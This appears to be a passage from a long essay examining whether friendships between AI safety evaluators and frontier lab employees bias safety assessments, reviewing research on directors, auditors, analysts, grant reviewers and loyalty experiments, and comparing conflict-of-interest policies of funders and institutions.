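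Schmidt studied 7,154 takeovers by listed American companies between 1994 and 2006, comparing the buyer's share price movement around the announcement with its expected movement. He counted a chief executive and a director as connected if they belonged to the same club, charity or university board of trustees, or had taken MBAs at the same business school within a year of each other. He left out professional bodies such as the American Bar Association because they have so many members that belonging to one is weak evidence of knowing another member, and the same is probably true of having a LessWrong account.

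Schmidt also corrected for connections that arise by chance. A chief executive who went to Harvard will share a background with many directors simply because Harvard produces so many of them. For each company, Schmidt drew 10,000 random boards from directors in the same state and counted only the connections beyond what the random boards had. By this measure, about a third of chief executives had a connection with at least one director.

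He then scored each takeover on how much the buyer needed supervision and how much it needed advice. Signs that it needed supervision included a lot of spare cash, little share-based pay for the chief executive and managers who were hard to remove. Signs that it needed advice included a young chief executive, several lines of business and a director who already sat on a board in the industry it was buying into.

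| Takeovers compared | Effect of a social tie on the buyer's share return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All, simple averages | −0.65 |
| All, allowing for company and deal | −0.26 |
| High need for supervision | −1.38 |
| Need for advice at or above the median | +1.17 |
| Need for advice above the median | +1.91 |
| High need for advice, low need for supervision | +2.06 to +2.19 |

The average buyer's return was only 0.61%, so the effects in the lower rows are large. The average effect of −0.26 is barely distinguishable from zero, so looking only at it would miss that friendship between directors and chief executives seemed to matter a good deal in both directions.

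Connected boards were also more common in takeovers with extreme losses or gains. Of the takeovers between 1998 and 2001 that cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion, 64% involved a connected chief executive, compared with 31% of all takeovers in those years. Of the takeovers that gained shareholders more than $1 billion, about 58% involved one. Big companies are more likely to gain or lose a billion dollars, and their chief executives probably sit on more charity boards, which would explain some of this. After allowing for such differences, Schmidt still found that connections raised the chance of an extreme loss more than fourfold where supervision mattered, and the chance of an extreme gain more than threefold where advice mattered.

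He did not claim to have proved cause and effect, although he reduced one risk by counting only directors who had served for at least three years, since they were unlikely to have joined because of the takeover. His outcome measure, the change in share price on the day a deal was announced, is also less reliable than it looks because it shows only whether investors liked the deal. Investors liked many deals in the late 1990s that turned out badly.

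METR does both kinds of work for labs. When a METR employee tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, both sides wanted her to find weaknesses, and engineers who trusted her had good reason to explain how the system worked. When METR reviews Anthropic's case that a model is safe enough, the company wants METR to agree. If evaluators are like Schmidt's directors, the same friendships could improve the test and weaken the review. A single rating of METR's overall independence would hide both effects.

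### Auditors who went to university with the client

An auditor resembles a third-party evaluator more than a director does, because she examines private records with the company's permission and then publishes a judgement that strangers rely on. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, used hand-collected data from China to compare auditors who had attended the same university as their client's executives with auditors who had not.

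The connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble. Their clients were also more likely to correct their profits downwards later. The favourable opinions alone wouldn't show bias, because an auditor who knows the finance director may have good grounds for thinking that the company will recover. But if the auditors had been generous because they were better informed, their clients should have needed fewer corrections. Investors also reacted less to these companies' reported profits, as though they already trusted those figures less.

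A related study looked at ties between auditors and members of the client's audit committee. It covered companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2004 and 2010, and one of the ties it counted was a committee member's being a dean, head of department or full professor at the auditor's old university, according to a summary by CUHK, the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Here, too, connected auditors gave fewer modified opinions, which are the formal warnings that something in the accounts is wrong or uncertain. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, which describes both studies with comments from a co-author, Wu Donghui, adds that when connected auditors did give a warning it tended to be milder. (*Guanxi* are personal connections that carry an expectation of mutual favours.)

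A company that intends to misreport its accounts might look for an auditor who knows its executives. In that case, some of these companies would have misreported under any auditor, and friendship would explain less of the misreporting than it seems to. But investors would still be relying on a favourable opinion from an auditor chosen for being lenient.

Fees make it even harder to isolate the effect of friendship. Connected auditors earned higher fees, which CUHK Business School interprets as the client returning a favour. So a lenient auditor may have been protecting her income, and the friendship may only have brought her the client. METR takes no payment from labs, so its evaluators don't have this incentive, though they may still want to be invited back.

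The Chinese ties did more damage where the company was badly governed and where the connected committee member chaired the committee or had an accounting background. They did less damage when the audit firm was large, presumably because it had more reputation to lose, and when it was based far from the client, presumably because the personal bond was weaker. Wu and his co-authors studied a country with weak law enforcement, and auditors who expect to be sued or struck off may behave better. But AI evaluators have less to fear from the law than Chinese auditors do.

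The finding about distance is encouraging for evaluators in London, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, that assess Californian companies. It is less encouraging when an evaluator and a lab both recruit from Berkeley. Distance might also be a weaker protection in AI than in Chinese auditing, because people in this field move between London and Berkeley and argue with each other online every day.

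### Analysts who got better tips, but only for buying

Stockbrokers employ analysts to study companies and advise investors whether to buy or sell their shares. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell‐Side School Ties*, asked whether analysts give better advice about companies run by people who went to the same university as the analyst. Their 2008 working paper of the same title gives a fuller account, covering 1,820 analysts and 56,994 recommendations made between 1993 and 2006.

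The researchers counted a tie if the analyst had attended the same institution as a director or senior officer of the company. Shares that analysts with a tie recommended buying returned 1.49% a month, compared with 1.04% for shares recommended by analysts without one. An investor who bought the first group and bet against the second would have earned about 5.4% a year. In the published version, the advantage is up to 6.6%. Because the same analyst usually had ties to some companies and not to others, the researchers could check that the advantage didn't just come from graduates of good universities being better at the job.

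For advice to sell, they found no reliable difference between analysts with ties and those without. The "sell" group also included ratings of "hold" and shares the analyst had stopped covering. The researchers suggested that managers might pass on only good news to fellow alumni, or that the analysts heard both good and bad news and, by an unspoken agreement, acted only on the good.

Outsiders can't tell from the recommendations which of these two explanations is right, and the difference matters for AI. If lab staff tell their friends only the good news, an evaluator with friends at a lab is being misled and could protect herself by discounting what they say. If she also hears the bad news and doesn't use it, the problem is with her. Either way, the finding is uncomfortable for people who defend social ties as a source of information. The analysts knew more than their rivals, and investors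 who followed their positive recommendations made money, but this knowledge didn't lead to sharper criticism of their friends' companies.

In October 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which required companies to give important information to all investors at the same time. Before the rule, the analysts' advantage on buy recommendations was 0.68 percentage points a month in the working paper, or about 8% a year. Afterwards it was 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and colleagues inferred that the analysts had mostly been getting private information, because a disclosure rule shouldn't have made much difference if they had just been good at judging the character of people from their own university.

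This is the clearest evidence in any of these professions that personal ties transmit information, but the timing leaves room for doubt. The technology boom had collapsed a few months earlier, and prosecutors and regulators were closely examining analysts' conflicts of interest at the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rule had no large effect in their earlier study of mutual fund managers, who also did better on companies run by fellow alumni. The fund managers may have got their advantage in another way, or the scrutiny of analysts may have reduced the analysts' advantage when the rule alone would not have.

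As a check, the researchers looked at Britain, where the law did not change in 2000. The advantage from school ties there was 1.87 points a month and didn't shrink, though the sample had only about 30 analysts and 77 companies a year. The result complicates the main conclusion, because Britain had restricted selective disclosure since the 1980s, yet school ties were worth more there than in America before it had such a rule. How firmly a rule is enforced, and how seriously people take it, may matter as much as whether it exists.

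Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) describe a survey of research that concluded Regulation FD had largely ended the benefits of access to managers. They doubt this, because several of the studies used indirect signs of access, such as living nearby or having attended the same university, and analysts could still be learning from managers in subtler ways.

A law requiring labs to publish their safety test results to everyone at once would presumably also reduce some of the advantage of evaluators with friends inside. Whether the public would gain depends on how the labs responded. American companies could comply with Regulation FD by sharing information with everyone or with no one, and the analysts' returns don't show which they did.

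The working paper also found that, before the rule, an increase of two standard deviations in an analyst's number of school ties raised the chance of appearing in *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of star analysts from 9.2% to 20.1%. Yet the stars' recommendations did no better than other analysts', although earlier research had found that stars were better at forecasting profits. Prominent AI safety researchers may likewise owe some of their standing to whom they know. If so, the people journalists call first would be better connected than the field as a whole, but no more accurate.

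### Referees who know the author's work

Scientists in small fields often judge the work of people they have met. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Committees of scientists score these applications, and Li counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the preceding years.

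Applicants who are close to many committee members may simply be better scientists, so comparing them with other applicants would not show whether closeness itself helped them. Li instead compared applicants who were close to the same number of members but happened to be close to different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She judged the committees' choices by the publications and citations that the proposed research later produced, which she could often trace even for rejected applications.

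Li found that reviewers were biased in favour of applicants in their own area but also better at telling good applications from bad ones there. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial strangers might have led to worse decisions. These reviewers resemble the invented judge with friends at a lab, who was too generous but better informed.

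The comparison is limited because Li's measure is based on citations, which indicate intellectual closeness rather than friendship. Her standard of quality also comes from the same community that did the reviewing. If a clique of scientists overrates its own members' grant applications, it will probably overrate and over-cite their papers too, which would make the biased reviewers look perceptive.

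Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The sociology of scientific validity*, came closer to measuring personal connection. They took 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE and counted the steps between each reviewer and the authors in the co-authorship network. A co-author was one step away, a co-author's other co-authors were two steps away, and so on. PLOS ONE tells reviewers to judge only whether the work is sound, not whether it is important, but they still scored papers about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the authors.

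The researchers found that reviewers who were distant from the authors were still more favourable than reviewers who were very distant, though neither group had anything obvious to gain by favouring them. They concluded that much of the effect came from schools of thought, since scientists who are near one another in the network tend to agree about which methods are sound. Excluding the authors' close colleagues as reviewers would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

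The study shows a difference between reviewers who were close to the authors and those who were distant, but it does not show which group was mistaken because it had no independent measure of whether the papers were sound. The close reviewers may have understood the methods better and been right to trust them, or the distant reviewers may have been unfairly hostile.

This finding may fit AI safety best, because an evaluator with no friends at a lab may still share its staff's assumptions about testing. Avoiding those assumptions would require people trained in other fields, such as security engineers or aviation safety investigators, who would know less about the models.

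### Which findings might apply to AI labs

Labs have the same kind of power over their overseers as the chief executives in Kim's study had over committee places. Anthropic selected METR, and OpenAI chose which dates the Hugging Face investigators could examine. Labs also control most of the information, as the companies that analysts covered did before 2000. The results about advice, selection and one-sided tips all come from arrangements like these, and I would be surprised if AI were an exception.

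The ties between the AI safety community and frontier lab employees differ from those in these studies and are probably stronger. Two directors who both went to Yale will usually protect each other less than a husband and wife would. Most of the studies also include many pairs who don't know each other, which dilutes the measured effect. If only one in five analysts with a school tie had a contact at the company, and only those analysts did better, their advantage would be five times the 0.45 points a month that Cohen and colleagues measured. An actual friendship could therefore affect an evaluator's judgement much more than these studies suggest, for good or ill.

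Auditors and directors also have duties they can't easily ignore. An auditor who overlooks false accounts can lose her licence, and shareholders can sue a director. An evaluator who is too lenient with a lab risks her reputation and perhaps a donor's support. But an auditor who is too harsh may lose a paying client, a risk METR doesn't face because it has no paying clients.

Campaigners and bloggers who criticise labs from outside don't closely resemble any of these professions. Nobody gives them confidential records or asks for their approval. Analysts are the closest match, since anybody can publish an opinion about a company, but clients notice if an analyst keeps recommending bad shares.

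### No agreed result to check against

Cohen and colleagues compared judgements with share prices, Guan and colleagues with corrected accounts, and Li with later publications. These measures are imperfect, but people in those professions broadly agree that a good analyst picks shares that rise and a good auditor does not approve accounts that later prove false. Without such a measure, a researcher could show that evaluators with friends at a lab judge it more favourably, as Teplitskiy and colleagues showed for reviewers, but not whether they judge it too favourably.

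No comparable result exists for the judgment that a model is safe enough to release. If an accident follows, the judgment was probably wrong, but serious accidents are meant to be rare, so a long run without one is only weak evidence that it was right. Suppose one evaluator thinks that each new release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another thinks 5%. The chance of 20 releases without a disaster is 82% on the first estimate and 36% on the second, so after such a run, someone who had initially thought the two equally likely to be right should think it about 70% likely that the first was right. That is hardly enough to conclude that the first evaluator was right or that the second was biased, and by then the models would have changed so much that the early releases might be no guide to the risk of later ones.

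An evaluator can also look like an alarmist when a lab heeds her warning, because the lab repairs the weak safeguard and nothing goes wrong. Auditors have a milder version of this problem. A company may correct its accounts before publishing them, but the auditor and the company at least agree afterwards on what was wrong.

Many disputes about labs are about values rather than facts. Anthropic's critics and defenders could agree on the probability of every kind of accident and still disagree about whether a company should build the technology at those odds. In that case, later events would not show that friendship had made one side too lenient.

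Narrower results might still be useful. A lab's correction of its own safety claims, such as Anthropic's revised description of its cyber incidents, is the closest equivalent to a company's correction of its financial accounts. For each lab claim that an outsider had endorsed, researchers could record whether the lab later withdrew or corrected it and whether the outsider had friends there. They could also record when a second team found a serious flaw in a system that a first team had passed, and whether the first team had friends at the lab.

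Such a record would make scrupulous labs look worse than careless ones, because a lab that never looks for its mistakes finds none to correct. The Chinese auditing study has the same weakness, but there it probably made the researchers' case look weaker than it was, since companies with friendly auditors presumably found it easier to avoid being caught.

The bigger obstacle is the small number of cases. If labs later corrected 10% of the claims endorsed by evaluators without friends there and 20% of those endorsed by evaluators with friends there, the difference would be serious. But a researcher would need about 200 endorsements of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. METR published nine assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI between January and early November 2026. An assessment may endorse a dozen claims, but claims in the same report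 tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately would help less than it seems.

Cohen and colleagues got more from their data by comparing each analyst's judgments of companies where she had university ties with her judgments of other companies. Researchers could do the same for an AI evaluator only if she assessed several labs on similar terms and told them who her friends were. Cohen and colleagues could look up where analysts had gone to university, but nobody publishes a list of friendships between evaluators and lab employees.

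## Experiments on judging and criticising friends

Experiments can test whether friendship makes people more lenient, even without a published list of friendships. Experimenters can randomly assign volunteers to treatments, such as picturing a friend or working in a team with strangers for an hour. If one group is more lenient, the friendship is the likely cause. But in most of these experiments, either the friendship is new or the misconduct is imaginary.

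### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they had nothing to do with it. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser designed their 1970 experiment to show that bad news alone could cause this reluctance. They tried to rule out other explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger and what the messenger stood to gain or lose. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010), which reports a later experiment with 114 people, calls the effect a robust finding.

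A field experiment from the 1970s found that people were reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers. The experimenters left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Each card carried good or bad news for the addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. People returned more of the good-news cards, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid (*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979)).

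The finders didn't know the addressee, so they can't have been protecting a friend, but they may have been sparing a stranger's feelings. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people that supports this explanation. Messengers were most reluctant to pass on bad news, and it made no difference whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text or by email. Their reluctance seemed to come mostly from a private fear of distressing the recipient.

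An evaluator with no friends at a lab may therefore still soften bad news for its engineers. These experiments compared good news with bad, not friends with strangers, so they can't show how much friendship adds. If the motive is to avoid causing distress, though, it is probably stronger when the messenger likes the recipient.

### Reporting a friend

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, compared people's willingness to report friends and strangers. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website for small paid tasks, and described seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Participants rated how likely they would be to report each offence, depending on who had committed it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

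| Who committed the offence | 83 participants | 142 participants | 151 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.32 | 5.42 | 5.23 |
| Acquaintance | 5.02 | 5.16 | 4.89 |
| Close friend | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.09 |
| Close family member | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.74 |

In all three samples, willingness to report fell much more between an acquaintance and a close friend than between a stranger and an acquaintance. If the same is true of criticism, an evaluator with many acquaintances at a lab but no close friends there could get most of the new information that Granovetter expected from weak ties and still judge the lab almost as severely. However, every participant rated all four relationships, so some may have guessed what was being tested and exaggerated the differences.

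Before answering, participants in the two larger samples (142 and 151 people) wrote short essays arguing that justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had argued for justice were more willing to report offenders, by 0.51 points in the first of these studies and 0.37 in its replication. In the first, the difference was 0.88 points when the offender was a family member and 0.11 when the offender was a stranger. The replication showed the same pattern less clearly. Participants could have inferred from the essay question how they were expected to answer, but in the replication the researchers presented the essay and the ratings as two separate studies, and hardly anyone voiced suspicion.

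Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people about real events. Of the 61 who described reporting somebody they knew, 44 gave reasons that independent readers classed as fairness. Of the 74 who described keeping quiet, 36 gave reasons to do with loyalty. People who kept quiet out of fear may prefer to remember it as loyalty.

Participants could report someone in only one of the five studies. The 157 participants saw sloppy typing, supposedly by the previous worker, and could recommend barring that worker from future tasks. Those who had written about fairness among fellow workers were more inclined to report the worker than those who had written about loyalty, with averages of 4.36 and 3.72 out of 7. The worker was a fictional stranger, and the worst penalty was losing access to some small jobs.

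### Worse offences

*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) describes ten experiments, with 2,847 people, on how the severity of an offence affects people's willingness to protect a friend. Participants imagined, for example, watching someone steal a smartphone and then being questioned about it by a police officer. They were more willing to protect people close to them than strangers, and the difference was larger for more serious offences.

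*Our Dictator Called Love*, a replication of a later experiment on the same question, found that participants were less willing to protect anyone who had done something serious than someone who had done something minor. But their willingness fell less for people they were close to, so the gap between how they treated close and distant people widened. An evaluator might similarly criticise a friend's lab harshly over a serious lapse, but still much less harshly than she would criticise a lab of strangers.

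Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, counted more than 25 American experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, in which people consistently protected those close to them. For severe offences, people were about 0.9 standard deviations more protective of close offenders than of distant ones. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person judging someone close is more protective than about four in five people judging someone distant.

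Baldwin and colleagues had each participant name someone they knew, either closely or distantly, and imagine that person committing a crime. On a scale from 1 to 6, the 361 Americans rated their likelihood of lying to the police at 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant. The 336 Japanese participants gave 3.56 and 3.15, and were also more likely to call reporting the offender loyal. The researchers didn't preregister the study's design and analysis, and each sample included only people who did small jobs online. Still, if culture can narrow the gap between close and distant ties, a community that prizes frankness might narrow it too.

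Participants rarely seem to have excused the friend. Sowden explains in *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that they knew the act was wrong but thought lying served both their own interests and their friend's. They also said they would punish the friend themselves. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five preregistered experiments with 2,170 people. Participants wanted the authorities to punish a close offender less than a distant one, but were more likely to confront the close one directly.

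If an evaluator left a cancelled test out of her report but berated the engineer in private, she would be behaving much as these participants said they would. Anyone who judged her severity by her publications alone would underestimate it.

Weidman and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to tell the truth about a friend's serious offence when they thought about the dilemma in the third person, using their own name instead of "I".

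### Bias that people believe

Evidence about a lab's safety is usually more ambiguous than the sight of a friend stealing a phone, so someone judging it can be biased without noticing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. They told a random half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

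The companies were fictional, so the auditors had never met anyone from them, and no fee depended on their answers. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The result was only just statistically significant, and the two groups' own valuations didn't differ reliably.

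Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, with people who weren't professional auditors, to find out whether such judges believe what they report. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents gave a public opinion of the company's value, then a private estimate to the experimenter. They earned an extra $3 if the private estimate came within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, so an agent who had knowingly slanted the public opinion would have had reason to correct it in private. But agents' private estimates were biased too, both in this experiment, which varied how they were paid, and in the other, which varied how close they were to their clients. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their biased assessments.

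An extra $3 may not have been enough to make people think again, and some may have wanted to be consistent. The agents had also just argued for one side, so they resemble a former lab employee who used to defend the company more than an evaluator with a friend there. Even so, the experiments suggest that an evaluator who sincerely reports no bias may still have one. If so, penalties for dishonesty wouldn't help much, because she believes what she reports.

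### Whose good opinion matters

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argued that auditors couldn't be impartial under the existing system, however honest they were. *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (King, 2002) tested whether loyalty to other auditors could counteract the bias.

King paired 44 students playing managers with 44 playing auditors. Each manager chose whether to steal about 48%, 70% or 88% of an investor's money, and the auditor guessed which. An auditor who guessed too low checked too little and might have to pay damages, but learned about any damages only at the end. In half of the pairs, the manager could send nonbinding messages about his intentions, and the auditor could see how much he stole in the first five rounds. A manager could therefore earn a good reputation early and exploit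 it later.

Auditors who received messages trusted their managers more than auditors who received none, and their managers stole more. The extra trust disappeared when the auditors had met one another beforehand and knew that the experimenter would tell the group which of them had the highest damages, even though their financial incentives were unchanged. King concluded that accounting firms should keep building strong bonds within audit teams.

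METR might get the same protection if its staff would be embarrassed to tell colleagues that a lab had fooled them. But the auditors in the game belonged to a group with no managers. In the AI safety community, the people whose respect an evaluator wants may include lab employees, or may think it worse to accuse a lab unfairly than to trust it too much. The same social pressure would then lead her to trust the lab more.

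King's experiment also had only 11 pairs in each setting, and he introduced the acquaintance and the threat of exposure together, so the threat alone may have produced the result. In that case, evaluators who never meet might be just as careful if somebody published the lab claims each had endorsed that later proved false.

*The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism* reports another auditing experiment, in which group membership had no significant effect on how much participants disagreed with earlier judgements, although it did change their confidence. Participants disagreed more if they had formed their own expectations before reading the previous year's work. An evaluator could likewise write down what an adequate safety test would involve before opening the lab's report.

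### From a stolen phone to a frontier lab

In the experiments on loyalty, the friend is the offender, whereas a safety researcher's friend usually just works for the company she is judging. Her criticism might embarrass him or lower the value of his shares, or he might agree with it and be glad that somebody said it. The friendship could therefore affect her judgement much less than it would if she had watched him commit a crime.

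Most of the evidence also comes from students and online workers predicting their own behaviour. According to Matthew Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, Weidman and colleagues thought their participants might be more willing to lie for someone they loved than they predicted. Experts whose reputations depend on accuracy might be more careful than these participants, though the auditors in Moore's study were experts and still favoured their imaginary client.

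None of these experiments tested critics who have many friends at a lab and believe its technology could kill everyone. The psychologists Forbes and Stellar, who also found that people are more forgiving of those close to them, told Neuroscience News in *We Are More Forgiving When People Close to Us Misbehave* that they hadn't studied extremely severe acts, which would strain a relationship more. Stellar thought that belonging to the same group might have similar effects to friendship, but called for research on it.

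Such a critic may feel loyal to humanity as well as to her friends. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between such loyalties, and that drawing attention to the wider group may make speaking up easier. But the critic may also believe that she can protect humanity best by keeping her friends' trust and influencing the lab through them. This may be the most persuasive reason for silence among people who think the stakes are enormous, but experiments about petty crime leave it out, because people who cover for a shoplifter can't believe they are helping the shop.

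### An experiment on AI safety researchers

An experiment could test some of this by showing outside safety researchers identical evidence that a lab broke a commitment and randomly varying which lab is named.

Weeks before seeing the scenario, participants would complete a long questionnaire about their work, which would also ask how many close friends, partners and housemates they had at each lab and what they thought of each lab. The main comparison would use people with close friends at one lab and none at another, and a coin toss would decide which of the two labs appeared in the scenario. In the scenario, the lab promises to have outsiders test every model before release, then skips the test for one model and tells nobody. The researchers would label the scenario as hypothetical, because a convincing forgery about a real company could circulate as a rumour.

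Each participant would privately rate the seriousness of the lapse from 0 to 10, then write a short comment for publication under her own name. Other people would score the comments for harshness with the lab's name removed. Lower private ratings for a friend's lab would suggest participants really saw its lapse as less serious. Equal ratings followed by milder comments would suggest they were holding back criticism. Participants could also say whether they would contact someone at the lab privately, as people in the punishment experiments tended to do.

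Labs have different reputations, so the study would need people with friends at each. With two labs, the private ratings might look like this:

| Invented average ratings of seriousness | Lab A broke the commitment | Lab B broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with friends only at Lab A | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Participants with friends only at Lab B | 7.0 | 6.5 |

People with friends at one lab rate that lab's lapse 1 point less serious than people with friends at the other lab do. Overall, participants also rate Lab B's lapse half a point more serious than Lab A's, perhaps because of Lab B's reputation. Someone who studied only people with friends at Lab A would see a 1.5-point difference between the two lapses and overestimate the effect of friendship.

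The coin toss would decide which lab each person judged but not who their friends were, so homophily could still explain some of the leniency. Comparing people who had given the lab similar ratings in the questionnaire would help, but a second coin toss would be better. It would assign people about to judge their friends' lab to first spend a few minutes describing either one of those friends or a friend in another field. Because the assignment would be random, a difference between the two groups would have to come from having the friend in mind. That difference would probably understate the full effect of friendship, because some people would be thinking of their friends anyway.

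If the difference between friends' labs and other labs were 0.36 standard deviations, as large as the effect of the essays in the Waytz replication, the researchers would need about 120 people on each side of the main comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.9, they would need about 20 on each side. Detecting the smaller effect would require recruiting a large part of such a small field. The researchers would also have to collect the answers within a few days, before participants who live together could compare their scenarios.

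People with close friends at every lab couldn't take part in the main comparison, because they would have no lab of strangers to judge. They are probably the best-connected evaluators and funders, whose leniency would matter most. The researchers could still compare how such a person judges a lab where she has ten friends with how she judges one where she has two.

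## Rules for handling personal ties, and whether disclosure works

Funders and evaluators have to decide who may judge a friend's work before such an experiment is done. Some already have rules in writing, and these are fairly similar on money but much less so on friendship.

### Funders who know their applicants

Open Philanthropy's grant investigators, who assess applications, sometimes know the applicants personally. The funder's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it does not turn such applicants away, because it would then miss some of its best chances to do good. Investigators instead report relevant relationships to the colleagues who approve grants.

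Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also published these relationships. It then generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly because some seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that mattered to the basic case for a grant. Its disclosure about OpenAI, from earlier that year, presumably survived for one of these reasons. The best-documented public case is therefore an exception to the removals, and readers can't tell how many similar relationships the removed disclosures described.

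Open Philanthropy later published a fuller summary of its internal procedure. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships that could affect her grants and updates it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, past employers and anyone who supports her financially. For serious conflicts, the legal team can tell her to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take her off the grant. Investigators aren't penalised for disclosing too much, but hiding a conflict can count as poor performance. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps the same general approach.

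Naming close friends is unusual among the rules considered here, but the published examples of personal ties all involve people who receive the money. Suppose an investigator is married to an Anthropic engineer, and a group that campaigns against Anthropic applies for a grant. She may never have met the applicants, and Anthropic isn't seeking a grant. A catch-all clause about other interests might require her to list her husband, but the examples wouldn't prompt her to think of him.

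The *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* divided relationships more finely. It was written for the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that makes grants to individuals and organisations. Its author posted it as a first draft for comment, and the fund may have changed it before adopting any rules.

| Fund member's relationship | Enough for recusal? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner of the applicant, or partner within the past year | Yes | To the other fund members |
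| Close relative of the applicant | Yes | To the other fund members |
| Had a substantial relationship with the applicant that ended over a year ago | No | Public, if the grant goes ahead |
| Housemate of the applicant | No | Public, if the grant goes ahead |
| Close friend of the applicant | No | Required, but to an unspecified audience |
| Ordinary friend of the applicant | No | None required |
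| Very close friend or partner works for the applicant | No | Public, if the grant goes ahead |

A close friend, for example, was someone the member had spent about four hours a month with over the past year, alone or in a small group. Members also had to disclose working with someone for more than 50 hours. The draft encouraged them to consider old quarrels and debts of gratitude as well. Most rules overlook hostility, and a test for friendship with OpenAI's staff would not detect an evaluator's grudge against the company.

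The last row matters most for judging labs, and another policy contradicted it. The Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting rules for all its funds that would require members to recuse themselves from decisions about an organisation that employed their partner or a close relative. If METR adopted these rules, an evaluator whose husband worked at Anthropic would have to recuse herself from assessing the company. Under the fund's own draft, she could assess it as long as METR published that her husband worked there.

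Several readers thought the draft was too lenient, and one wanted members to recuse themselves whenever a close friend was involved. The author replied that usually only one or two members knew enough to assess an application, and that the fund could spend at most an hour of everyone's time on each. In the author's experience, when members recused themselves, they stopped making the case for a project and nobody took their place, so applicants would be worse off for having got to know a grantmaker.

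Another reader answered that a recused member can still give the others information, that the others would then have to look harder at the application, and that recusal intrudes less on people's privacy than disclosure. I find this convincing for evaluators, who spend weeks on an assessment. An evaluator with a friend at the lab could spend a day briefing the colleague who replaces her, but a committee with an hour per grant would not have time for that.

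### Auditors, universities and scientific societies

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01 sets out when an auditor is not independent of a client. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for placing evaluators inside labs, describes the rule as defining the financial, employment and business relationships that impair independence. Family ties matter mainly when they involve one of these relationships. For example, an auditor's independence is impaired if her husband owns shares in the client. Her brother's job there impairs it if he can influence the accounts, which a delivery driver can't.

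A similar rule for labs would exclude an evaluator whose brother built the monitoring system she was testing, but not one whose brother worked in sales. Shares complicate this, since the spouse of almost any long-serving Anthropic employee has a large financial interest in the company. The auditing rule doesn't list friends, housemates or in-laws, but its general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement.

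The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises US auditors, requires broader disclosure. Before taking on a client, and every year afterwards, an audit firm must describe in writing all relationships that might reasonably be thought to affect its independence, which could include a close friendship. But the firm sends this report to the client's audit committee, so investors don't see it.

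The University of Cambridge's *Conflict of Interest Policy* counts the interests of anyone with a close personal connection to a member of staff, and gives partners, siblings and in-laws as examples. Dario Amodei is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, so the university's examples would cover that relationship and the American auditing rule's list would not. (Both would cover Karnofsky's wife.)

USASP, a scientific society, applies its conflict-of-interest policy to reviewers of grants and awards. The policy covers any financial or non-financial interest that could reasonably be expected to influence someone's judgement, or to appear to. This broad wording has no loopholes, but it relies on reviewers to recognise that a friendship might influence them, and experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that biased people often believe their own assessments. A threshold such as four hours of contact a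 month is easier to apply, but someone who sees a friend for three and a half hours would not have to disclose the friendship.

### Evaluators and labs

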